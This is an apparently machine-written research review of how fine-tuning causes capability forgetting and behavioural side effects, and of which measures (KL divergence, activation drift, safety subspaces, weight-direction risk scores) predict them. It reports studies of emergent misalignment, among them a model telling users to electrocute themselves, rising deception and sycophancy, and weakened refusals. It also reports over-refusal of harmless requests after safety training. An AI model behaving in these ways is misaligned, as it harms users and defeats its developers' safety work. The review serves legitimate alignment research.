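*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering the starting model's answers once was not enough to prevent capability loss, though the lemma might suggest it would be. In the paper's "Self-SFT" method, the starting model writes five answers per prompt and is then trained with SFT on the correct ones for two epochs, or passes through the data. After Self-SFT on MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lost an average of 34.6 percentage points across other tasks, compared with 0.3 after GRPO.

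A likely reason is that a model trained repeatedly on a few samples learns those samples instead of the distribution they came from. In experiments with Qwen models, generating new answers at the start of each epoch removed most or all of the extra forgetting. The KL penalty mattered less, since GRPO without it usually had a similar trade-off.

The match between teacher and student may also matter in SFT. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base. However, the Gemma model was already instruction-tuned, so it also had skills from post-training to lose. On the GPQA-Diamond science questions, the Qwen model trained by SFT beat the models trained by reinforcement learning, so offline training doesn't always cause more forgetting.

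### Does KL predict forgetting in other studies?

Chen and colleagues also tested the KL relation on 18 models. They made these by fine-tuning two small instruction-tuned models on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. In the "SFT" columns, the training answers came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each cell gives the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points, followed by forward KL.

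| Starting model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
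| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

Across all 18 models, the correlation between KL and the drop was 0.52. In every row, GRPO had both the lowest KL and the smallest drop. KL was much worse at separating the two kinds of SFT, as the one with the higher KL had the larger drop in only two of the six rows.

Pooling the tasks makes the relation between KL and forgetting look weaker, because KL values on Countdown are far larger, perhaps because they add up over long answers. Within each task, the same figures give correlations of 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. Each correlation is based on only six models and largely reflects the gap between GRPO and SFT. But KL values clearly can't be compared across tasks. GRPO on Countdown reached a KL of 70.6 without any forgetting, while Qwen lost 14 points after Self-SFT on MMLU at a KL of 3.0.

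Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, found no consistent correlation between KL per token on the training documents and forgetting on instruction following and mathematics. They used several variants of fine-tuning to teach assistants new facts from 5,000 invented news articles or about 3,200 biomedical documents.

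| Starting model | Training documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | News | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Biomedical | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | News | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation comes from only six points, so an observed correlation of 0.54 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9, and the mixed signs neither confirm nor refute the relation. The biomedical documents also caused less forgetting, so there was less lost capability to predict. For example, Llama's instruction-following score was 85.25 both before and after ordinary fine-tuning on them.

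Some researchers already use KL as a stand-in for forgetting. *GFT* (2026) reports that SFT produced the largest KL and the most forgetting, while GRPO kept the model close to its starting point. This repeats the contrast between methods but doesn't test whether KL predicts forgetting within either method.

### Prompts, direction or sample size?

Small samples can explain the mixed signs in the document study. They may also explain some of the reversals between the two kinds of SFT, because Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from 100 examples and reported a single value for each combination.

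The direction of KL is a less likely explanation. Chen and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues both used forward KL, and the two directions performed almost equally well in the toy task. Direction matters more in the training objective, where KL compares the model with its target instead of its starting checkpoint. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a model made of two bell curves, one for old behaviour and one for new. Minimising KL(data || model) on new data alone drives the weight of the old curve to zero, while minimising KL(model || target) barely changes the old curve if the target still includes it.

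The choice of prompts is a more serious problem. Measuring KL on the new task is practical because developers can't list every old task, but a model may change greatly on new prompts and hardly at all on old ones. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves an upper bound on forgetting in terms of KL measured on contexts the old model would produce on the old task. A KL penalty on new prompts prevents forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old.

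KL on the new task can therefore predict forgetting only to the extent that changes on that task spread to old tasks, and the amount of spread may differ between chemistry questions and news articles. Measuring KL on both sets of prompts for the same models would show how much the choice of prompts matters.

Even KL on old-task prompts may not correctly rank models by how much capability they lost. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions by SFT, then continued with reinforcement learning. On the old tasks, the final model had a larger forward KL from the starting model than the SFT model had, but it retained more of its earlier abilities. This doesn't contradict the upper limit, because a model can change its answers without making them worse.

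### Do preserved circuits explain it better?

Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning preserves more of the model's circuits, the sets of components that carry out tasks. They replaced the activations of attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) during a chemistry question with those from an altered question, and looked for heads where this could switch the model's answer. The starting model's circuit had 297 heads. The SFT model's circuit included 52% of them, and the circuit of the model with added reinforcement learning included 68%.

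Each circuit covers about half of the model's 576 heads, so some overlap is expected by chance. A random set as large as the SFT model's circuit would include, on average, 46% of the heads in the original circuit, and one as large as the reinforcement learning model's circuit would include 51%. The measured overlap is slightly above chance after SFT and clearly above chance after reinforcement learning. Repeating the search on the unchanged starting model would show how much of the difference between circuits comes from the search itself.

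The circuits are also ones the model uses for chemistry, the new task, so their preservation doesn't directly show that the circuits for older skills survived. The result covers one model, and the reinforcement learning started from the SFT model, so the experiment doesn't compare the two methods independently.

### What an average distance leaves out

Two models can move equally far by one measure but forget very different amounts. In a small experiment, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used maximum mean discrepancy to measure how far the distribution of a model's sampled outputs had shifted. The distance was 0.01093 for an SFT run and 0.01092 for on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's predictions on the model's own answers. The SFT model kept 82.6% of its earlier performance, while the distilled model kept 95.2%.

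Forgetting may come from a small share of the training tokens. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes most forgetting in SFT to "confident conflicts", where the model assigns high probability to one token and the training text contains another. Such tokens, which are rare in on-policy data, produce large gradients. Leaving them out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks.

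Whether a model loses a skill also seems to depend on when it learned that skill. Padmanabhan and colleagues compared scores on seven benchmarks before post-training, after it, and after further fine-tuning on documents. The table gives the scores on five of these benchmarks for Qwen 2.5 7B, with the news articles as the fine-tuning documents.

| Benchmark | Pretrained | Post-trained | After the news articles |
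|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 57.2 | 80.7 | 65.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH-Hard) | 27.4 | 49.9 | 24.5 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 56.1 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 29.1 | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 42.1 | 42.9 | 38.3 |

The skills that improved most in post-training generally declined most afterwards. The correlation between the gain and the later loss was 0.83 for this model and 0.56, 0.94 and 0.98 for three others. The gain and the loss are both calculated from the same post-trained score, so errors in that score push the correlation upwards. However, the drops in the table are too large for such errors to be the whole explanation.

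The team concludes that fine-tuning returns models towards their pretrained behaviour. That can't be the full explanation, because the mathematics score fell below the pretrained model's. But if the conclusion is even partly right, a model could lose skills while moving closer to its pretrained version. To predict forgetting, researchers should measure distance from the checkpoint that had the skills.

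### When more change means better scores

Larger weight changes can also go with better performance. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 12 base models, most with about 7 billion parameters, on ten datasets, producing 1,070 models. The weights changed most in the upper layers, but changes about 60% of the way through the network best tracked average accuracy gains.

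This study measured gains rather than forgetting, and an average gain can hide losses on individual tasks. Its starting models also hadn't learned to follow instructions, so they had more to gain than an assistant would. Weight change can reflect learning or damage, and telling them apart requires taking the starting point into account. The team also found that training on text with low perplexity under the starting model tended to give larger gains. On-policy answers also have low perplexity under that model.

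### Predicting forgetting before training

The measures described so far require a finished model. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tried to predict before the main training runs which facts a model would keep. For each fact, they tracked the log probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer. The model has forgotten the fact when this margin falls below zero.

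A linear approximation was built from how each margin responded to small weight changes during a reference run. It predicted the effects of other small changes with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but five forecasts of forgetting based on it failed. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times as large as any used to check the approximation.

They therefore calculated an upper limit on the chance of forgetting instead:

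P(forgotten) ≤ exp( −(a − R)² / ( 2( V + c(a − R)/3 ) ) )

Here a is the smallest distance in the reference run between the margin and a threshold just above zero, V estimates the variation from the random choice of training batches, and c is an upper bound on the effect of a single step. R measures how much the margin's sensitivity to weight changes varies during training. The formula applies only when R is smaller than a.

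With a = 1 and V = c = 0.05, the limit rises from 0.06% when R is 0 to 24% when R is 0.6. Assuming R = 0 made the limit fail in 14 of 112 combinations of model, data and training settings, while the full formula never failed. In 34,256 checks, no fact whose limit was below 5% was forgotten, but only 24% of the facts had a limit that low.

The formal guarantee covers only the linear approximation, so the evidence that the method works on real models is experimental. The tests used small adapters, 40 or 80 training steps and plain stochastic gradient descent. With Adam, the usual optimiser, the responses stopped scaling linearly after about ten steps, so the method may not work for ordinary fine-tuning.

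### Does safety training follow the same pattern?

Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, unlike teaching it chemistry, is meant to change its existing behaviour. By the lemma above, if a model refuses a request only once in 1,000 samples, the closest model that always refuses has a reverse KL of −ln 0.001, or 6.9 nats, from the original. A large KL on harmful prompts may therefore be unavoidable and needn't mean that the model has lost other skills. The safety-trained reasoning model described earlier changed greatly on safety prompts but lost less than one point on general benchmarks.

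Some safety training does reduce reasoning ability, a cost that researchers call the safety tax. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared three methods on five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all of them already post-trained:

- SafeChain uses SFT on safe answers from a larger model.
- ThinkSafe uses SFT on the model's own answers, after an instruction to refuse harmful requests and a filter for unsafe text.
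- OPSA, the new method, lets the model answer without special instructions. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the same answer with an added instruction to refuse harmful requests or help with harmless ones, and the model learns to match the copy's probabilities at every token.

The safety score is 100 minus the average of three rates of harmful answers and two rates of refusing harmless requests. The reasoning score is the average score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming. The table gives averages over the five models.

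| Model | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| SafeChain | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 85.7 | 64.8 |
| OPSA | 89.7 | 67.9 |

SafeChain lowered reasoning scores by an average of 4.5 points, ThinkSafe by 3.5 and OPSA by 0.4. ThinkSafe lowered the score of all five models. OPSA raised the scores of two, including Qwen3-8B (from 84.0 to 86.6), but lowered the score of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, from 51.7 to 48.0.

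The pattern matches the results from new-task training, where a model's own answers helped somewhat when fixed before training and more when sampled during it. But the gain may not come from on-policy training alone, because OPSA and ThinkSafe differ in other ways. OPSA learns from the copy's full probabilities instead of single tokens, and Fu and colleagues chose its refusal instruction from 30 candidates by how often each turned unsafe answers into safe ones.

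The study also doesn't test whether KL predicts the safety tax. Its KL measurements compare each model with a copy instructed to be safe, not with the ordinary starting model. A test would need to measure KL from the starting model for many safety-trained models, on both harmful and reasoning prompts.

The reasoning score also doesn't measure whether fine-tuning makes a model refuse more harmless requests. In Qwen3-1.7B, OPSA reduced the average rate of harmful answers from 49.2% to 3.9% but raised refusals on one set of harmless prompts from 0% to 20.8%, compared with 7.6% for ThinkSafe.

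## Which measures predict behavioural side effects?

A side effect of fine-tuning is a change in behaviour that the training wasn't meant to produce. Forgetting is one kind, but fine-tuning can also change what a model tends to say. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which training on only 100 harmless examples badly weakened models' refusals of harmful requests. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. The first known case was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which told users to electrocute themselves after fine-tuning on only insecure code. Other models begin to give false answers to factual questions they used to answer correctly, or reproduce less of the variety in people's answers to the same question.

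Most of the studies below start from an already aligned assistant, so they measure distance from that assistant rather than from the pretrained model.

### How do researchers score a side effect?

In most studies of emergent misalignment, researchers ask a model between eight and about fifty open-ended questions. A second model, the judge, rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. The measured rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, and a model that has merely become less competent can look misaligned.

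Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark called EMERGE to deal with these problems. It covers eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and hallucination, with about 400 test items each. Items from the same subject area as the training data don't count, since a model trained to give bad medical advice will naturally give more of it. For each behaviour, the benchmark compares the rate r before and after fine-tuning:

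shift = ( r_after − r_before ) / ( 1 − r_before )

The denominator is the headroom, or how far the rate could still rise. If deception rises from 60% to 77% of answers, the shift is 0.17/0.40 = 0.425. The same 17-point rise from 5% gives 0.17/0.95 = 0.18. Gemma 4 31B had an average deception shift of 0.425, and the models' deception rates before fine-tuning ranged from 46% to 70%, so the raw rise was probably between 13 and 23 points. A shift can't exceed 1 but can fall below −1. For example, a drop from 60% to 10% gives −1.25.

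The team fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. Training on the same prompts with good answers produced shifts near zero, so the bad answers were responsible. The result for Qwen3.8 may be weak evidence that it is robust, because the adapters (small sets of added weights) reached the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. In other models, the share of coherent answers fell by as much as 27 percentage points. The rates exclude incoherent answers, so they are based on a smaller and possibly unusual set of answers.

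The standard eight-question rate tracked the average shift well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but it often did not show which behaviour had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average rate of zero on the standard questions, yet it shifted discrimination by 0.18. A measure that predicts the standard rate may therefore fail to detect the change a developer cares about.

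### What happens in ordinary fine-tuned models?

The EMERGE models were trained on data chosen to cause problems. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) examines 213 adapters that other people had trained for Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B and published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The team gave each model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories. A judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, where 5 was the most harmful compliance, and the shift in a category was the change in the average score. The team then gave each shift one of five labels, from "substantially safer" to "substantially riskier".

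The most common label was evidently "largely unchanged", but its frequency varied by category and model family. In a held-out group of about 20 models, 65% of Qwen shifts in nine categories, including violence, hate and cyberattacks, had this label, compared with 48% in the other four (financial advice, adult content, copyright and political persuasion). For Gemma, the figures were 54% and 51%. A single safety score for a whole model would average over these differences.

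### Does the total distance predict lost safety?

In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) found that a model can lose its safety training while its representations drift less overall than they do in harmless fine-tuning. A threshold on total drift would therefore pass some unsafe models and reject some safe ones.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, give an argument for why neither weight change nor activation change is enough alone. Leaving aside the nonlinear function that follows, a layer multiplies its input activation h by a weight matrix W. To first order, fine-tuning changes the result by

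W · Δh + ΔW · h

so either a changed input or a changed matrix can alter it. Suppose ΔW is the row (0, 5) and the researchers test only prompts with the activation (1, 0). The product is 0 and nothing seems to have changed. A new prompt with the activation (0, 1) gives a change of 5. Small activation drift on one set of prompts is thus no guarantee for another.

The other half of the argument, that activations can shift even when the weights hardly change, applies to a single layer. In a whole model, the shift comes from changes to earlier layers' weights. Small changes there can add up, so limiting each weight update doesn't by itself usefully limit how far the output shifts.

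### Drift inside a safety subspace

The direction of a change may predict side effects better than its size does. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested this on three guard models, classifiers that screen requests before another model answers them. They fine-tuned each model on 2,000 harmless instructions, with and without a penalty meant to protect its safety representations.

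The team defined a safety subspace of 32 directions from the original model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Safety drift is the average length of the activation change inside this subspace, and the drift ratio is safety drift divided by the average length of the whole change. The Fisher score measures separation as the distance between the average harmful and average harmless activations, divided by the sum of the spreads within the two groups. The table gives values of these measures at the last layer. The team counted refusals by keyword on 20 harmful prompts.

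| Model | Refusals | Safety drift | Drift ratio | Fisher score | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, original | 85% | 0 | – | 0.68 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 0% | 48.6 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuned with penalty | 75% | 30.4 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| LlamaGuard 3, original | 5% | 0 | – | 0.62 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 15% | 46.0 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuned with penalty | 25% | 38.0 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
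| WildGuard, original | 35% | 0 | – | 0.97 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 5% | 17.2 | 0.65 | 1.01 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuned with penalty | 20% | 17.2 | 0.64 | 1.08 | 0.86 |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that CKA and the Fisher score predict safety better than drift does. Granite Guardian fits this conclusion, but the model seems to have broken altogether. The distance between its harmful and harmless averages was exactly zero. None of its 20 answers was recognisable as refusal or compliance, so reading a few of them would have revealed the problem.

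The other two models, LlamaGuard and WildGuard, don't fit this pattern. Both had a CKA of 0.83 after ordinary fine-tuning, but LlamaGuard's refusals rose by 10 points and WildGuard's fell by 30. WildGuard's Fisher score rose as its refusals fell. The behavioural scores are also crude, since each prompt changes the score by five points and a classifier's normal output often contains no refusal keyword. Even before fine-tuning, 90% of LlamaGuard's outputs matched neither category.

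Drift was no better at predicting safety failures. On a separate set of attacks, WildGuard's failure rate was 9.2% before fine-tuning, 17.1% after fine-tuning without the penalty and 3.6% after fine-tuning with it, although the two fine-tuned versions had almost the same safety drift and drift ratio. The study did not test whether a measure from some models could predict the safety of others.

The subspace is less specific than its name suggests, because only one of its 32 directions is built to separate harmful from harmless prompts. The rest mainly capture differences between prompts of the same kind, such as their topic. A random change in 4,096 dimensions would give a drift ratio of about √(32/4096), or 0.09, and WildGuard's 0.65 is far above that. But fine-tuning may simply move activations along whichever directions already vary most. A subspace made from ordinary prompts about two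 harmless topics would be a fairer control than a random change.

### Do safer models separate harmful prompts more?

Alignment tends to push the activations for safe and harmful prompts apart. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* proposes a distance between the two groups as a measure of this effect and reports that it is a statistically significant indicator of safety. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) applies the idea to Qwen-7B using each prompt's last-token activation in the last layer and the Bhattacharyya distance,

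D = −ln ∫ √( p(h) q(h) ) dh

where p and q are the distributions of safe and harmful activations. The distance is 0 if they coincide and grows as their overlap shrinks. For two bell curves of equal width σ whose centres are 4σ apart, it is 2.

Every aligned version separated the prompts more than the base model did, and on-policy training produced the smallest increase. The paper treats greater separation as greater robustness because earlier work reported that the two are correlated. WildGuard gives reason not to assume this for a model that has had further fine-tuning. Laubrock's probes showed that a model may not use a distinction that its activations contain.

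### Movement along danger directions in the weights

Wang and colleagues looked for side effects in the direction of the weight update. They fine-tuned an aligned model on unsafe answers and called the resulting update the danger direction. They took a safety direction from the update produced by DPO on safety preferences. Then they fine-tuned the original model on harmless instructions and tracked how far its weights moved along each direction.

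In Qwen3-8B, movement along the danger directions grew throughout training on 5,000 harmless examples, while movement along the safety direction stayed near zero. An automatic safety score fell from about 5 to below 1. The score dropped only from 5 to 4 while the projection onto the danger directions rose from 0 to 6, and most of the decline came later, when the weights were moving more slowly. The same distance along the same direction can therefore lower the safety score much more at one point in training than at another.

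The general pattern held for three models and two datasets. However, the harmless training and the danger directions both used SFT, whereas the safety direction came from DPO, so some of the movement towards "danger" may occur in any SFT run. Measuring movement along a third direction, from SFT on harmless answers to unrelated prompts, would show how much.

The team also used the directions to make predictions, which is stronger evidence. They computed the update that one training step on each example would cause, and scaled that update to the same length in every weight matrix. The example's risk score was the update's projection onto the danger direction minus its projection onto the safety direction. They then trained a separate model on each of five groups of 1,000 examples, from the riskiest to the safest, and measured how often each model gave harmful answers to harmful questions. In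 the table, the scores came from one model or training method and the fine-tuning used another.

| Scores from | Fine-tuned model | Group 1 (riskiest) | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 27.3% | 6.6% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 79.6% | 71.1% | 33.6% | 28.4% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | 55.1% | 22.2% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 7.1% |
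| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 28.9% | 9.8% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, adapters | Qwen3-8B, all weights | 10.7% | 7.8% | 5.3% | 3.8% | 2.6% |

The ranking carried over in every case, so the scores predict side effects in models that weren't used to compute them. They predict only the ranking, not the rate of harmful answers, which ranged from 11% to 80% for the riskiest group.

A method that doesn't use the model's weights can achieve part of this success. When the weight-based scores and the fine-tuning used the same model, the riskiest and safest groups differed by 49.9 points on average. For a reward model that only read the training examples, the difference was 43.8 points. The reward model was much worse in the middle of the range, and its five groups came out in the right order in one of six tests, compared with 10 of 12 for the weight-based scores. The weight-based scores also depend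 on where in training the team computes them. At a less sensitive starting point, the gap between the riskiest and safest groups for Qwen3-8B on one dataset shrank from 68.7 to 37.3 points.

### Can internal changes predict shifts in new models?

Yoshida and colleagues tested prediction most directly. They trained a probe on fine-tuned models' activations to predict whether each model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category. They also trained introspection adapters, which make a fine-tuned model describe how its behaviour has changed. Their version, DAIA, reads the original model's layer outputs and the changes from fine-tuning as separate inputs. The table gives accuracy on the three-way prediction.

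| Test cases | Model family | Always the most common label | Probe | DAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | Qwen | 64.6% | 66.4% | 72.6% |
| New models, familiar categories | Gemma | 53.7% | 50.9% | 60.6% |
| Familiar models, new categories | Qwen | 43.7% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Familiar models, new categories | Gemma | 45.0% | 64.7% | 61.2% |
| New models, new categories | Qwen | 48.4% | 45.0% | 56.3% |
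| New models, new categories | Gemma | 51.0% | 47.1% | 51.9% |

Both methods did well on new categories when they had data on the model's behaviour in other categories. For a new model in a new category, which is closest to what an auditor faces, the probe was less accurate than always answering "largely unchanged", and DAIA beat that constant answer by eight points for Qwen and one for Gemma. However, accuracy overstates how useful the constant answer is, because that answer never identifies a model that became riskier.

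The activation changes from fine-tuning were not enough by themselves to predict behavioural side effects. On new Qwen models and new categories, DAIA's macro-F1 on the five-way labels was 32.5 when it was given both the changes and the activations they are added to. With only the changes, it scored 17.4, barely above the 16.9 for random guessing. Macro-F1 gives rare and common labels equal weight. The effect of a change seems to depend on the activations it is added to.

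### Drift on old facts and new hallucinations

Hallucination is a clearer case because researchers can check which facts a model knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on known facts outside the training data rose to 93% as it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Training on known facts alone caused no such fall.

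Self-distillation reduced the loss to about 2 points. This method uses a KL penalty to keep the model's predictions on the training text close to those of a frozen copy from early in training. The model still learned nearly as many new facts.

To see what changes inside the model, the team taught it 10,000 invented places and their countries, then measured drift on real places from the held-out facts. Drift is 1 minus the cosine between a place name's activations at layer 14 before and after training. It reached about 11% under SFT and 5% under self-distillation. SFT on places with random codes for names also gave 5%, with little forgetting. About 5% therefore seems to come from learning the task, while the extra 6 points under SFT on the invented places accompany the forgetting. These drift figures come from training on invented places, so they can't be matched directly to the accuracy losses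 of 15 and 2 points.

The team's explanation is interference. If a model stores a fact as a link from a subject's activation (its key, k) to an answer, learning a new fact changes the scores for an old one in proportion to the dot product k_new · k_old. Teaching the model that the invented "Bergadena" is in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece, because the names have similar activations. This gives a prediction that researchers can make before any fine-tuning:

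| Invented names | Similarity to real cities before training | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Pieces of city names, two replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Pieces of city names, one replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Pieces of city names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The order matches the prediction, but four conditions and one kind of fact are not enough to establish a formula. Total weight distance was less useful. A penalty that kept the weights close to an earlier checkpoint left the loss at around 10 points unless it was strong enough to stop the model from learning the new facts.

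### Preference training and lost coverage

Training a model to give answers people prefer may stop it from giving the answers people write. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* by using only human-written answers from Reddit and StackExchange and their votes. They fine-tuned Qwen and Llama assistants on all the answers to each question, weighting answer i in proportion to exp(λsᵢ), where sᵢ is its standardised vote score. All answers count equally when λ = 0, popular answers count more when λ is positive, and unpopular answers count more when λ is negative.

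Suppose a question has two answers with scores of 1 and −1. At λ = 1 their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the KL divergence from equal weights is 0.43 nats. At λ = −1 the weights swap and the divergence is the same.

The trained models behaved similarly. With λ at either 1 or −1, they gave unseen human answers a lower probability than the equally weighted model did, for both models and both sites. The team then shuffled the weights among the answers to each question. All 40 shuffled runs lost at least as much coverage as the run that followed real votes, but only the real votes produced the full gain in preference for popular answers. The amount of lost coverage thus shows how unevenly the training weighted the answers, but it can't be used to tell whose preferences the training followed.

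### Why a likelihood shift may not reach the text

Measuring the probability of a fixed bad answer takes less compute and is less noisy than sampling and judging new answers. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) used both methods on versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. For each prompt, they computed the difference in average log probability per token between a fixed misaligned answer and a fixed aligned one. On the 50 pairs from which they derived their misalignment directions, fine-tuning shifted this difference towards the misaligned answer by 0.41 to 0.47.

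A shift of that size may not show in the text the model generates. Suppose both answers have 100 tokens, with an average log probability of −1.5 per token for the bad one and −1.0 for the good one. Raising the bad answer's average by 0.4 makes that answer e⁴⁰ times as likely, but it is still about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times less likely than the good answer. As in the token-rank test, the fixed answer may also begin in a way the model would almost never write itself.

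The margin can also be close to zero when a model often gives misaligned answers. On nine test prompts, the three fine-tuned models had average margins of −0.009, 0.013 and −0.022, so they barely favoured either fixed answer. In free generation, they gave misaligned answers to the same prompts 39%, 51% and 42% of the time. A model can give many misaligned answers besides the fixed one used to compute the margin, so Haseeb and Tahir warn that the margin doesn't directly estimate misalignment in generated text.

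Yuan and colleagues found that the two kinds of measurement gave conflicting results after ordinary DPO. When they started from an assistant that hadn't been fitted to the human answers, DPO made unseen human answers less likely but moved the generated text closer to human text in three of four settings.

### How much of the change is the side effect?

Even an accurate measure of total change in the text doesn't show how much of that change concerns a particular behaviour. One way to find out is to sort both models' answers by a plain description, such as "misaligned" or "over 200 words", and compare how often each model's answers fit it. Sorting answers into groups can't increase the total variation between two models, so the difference in rates is at most the total variation between the full texts. Dividing the difference in rates by that total variation gives the share of the change that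 the description accounts for.

Suppose fine-tuning raises the share of misaligned answers from 2% to 30%, and the share of answers over 200 words from 20% to 80%. If the total variation between the models' answers is 0.8, misalignment accounts for 0.28/0.8, or 35%, and length for 0.60/0.8, or 75%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because many answers are both long and misaligned. In this example, a developer who tracked only total variation would mostly be tracking length.

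The total variation between the two models' answers is the hard part to measure. Researchers can estimate a lower bound by training a classifier to guess which model wrote an answer. If it is right 90% of the time on equal numbers of new answers from each model, the total variation is at least 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. A better classifier might find a larger difference, so a share of the total calculated from this bound may be too high.
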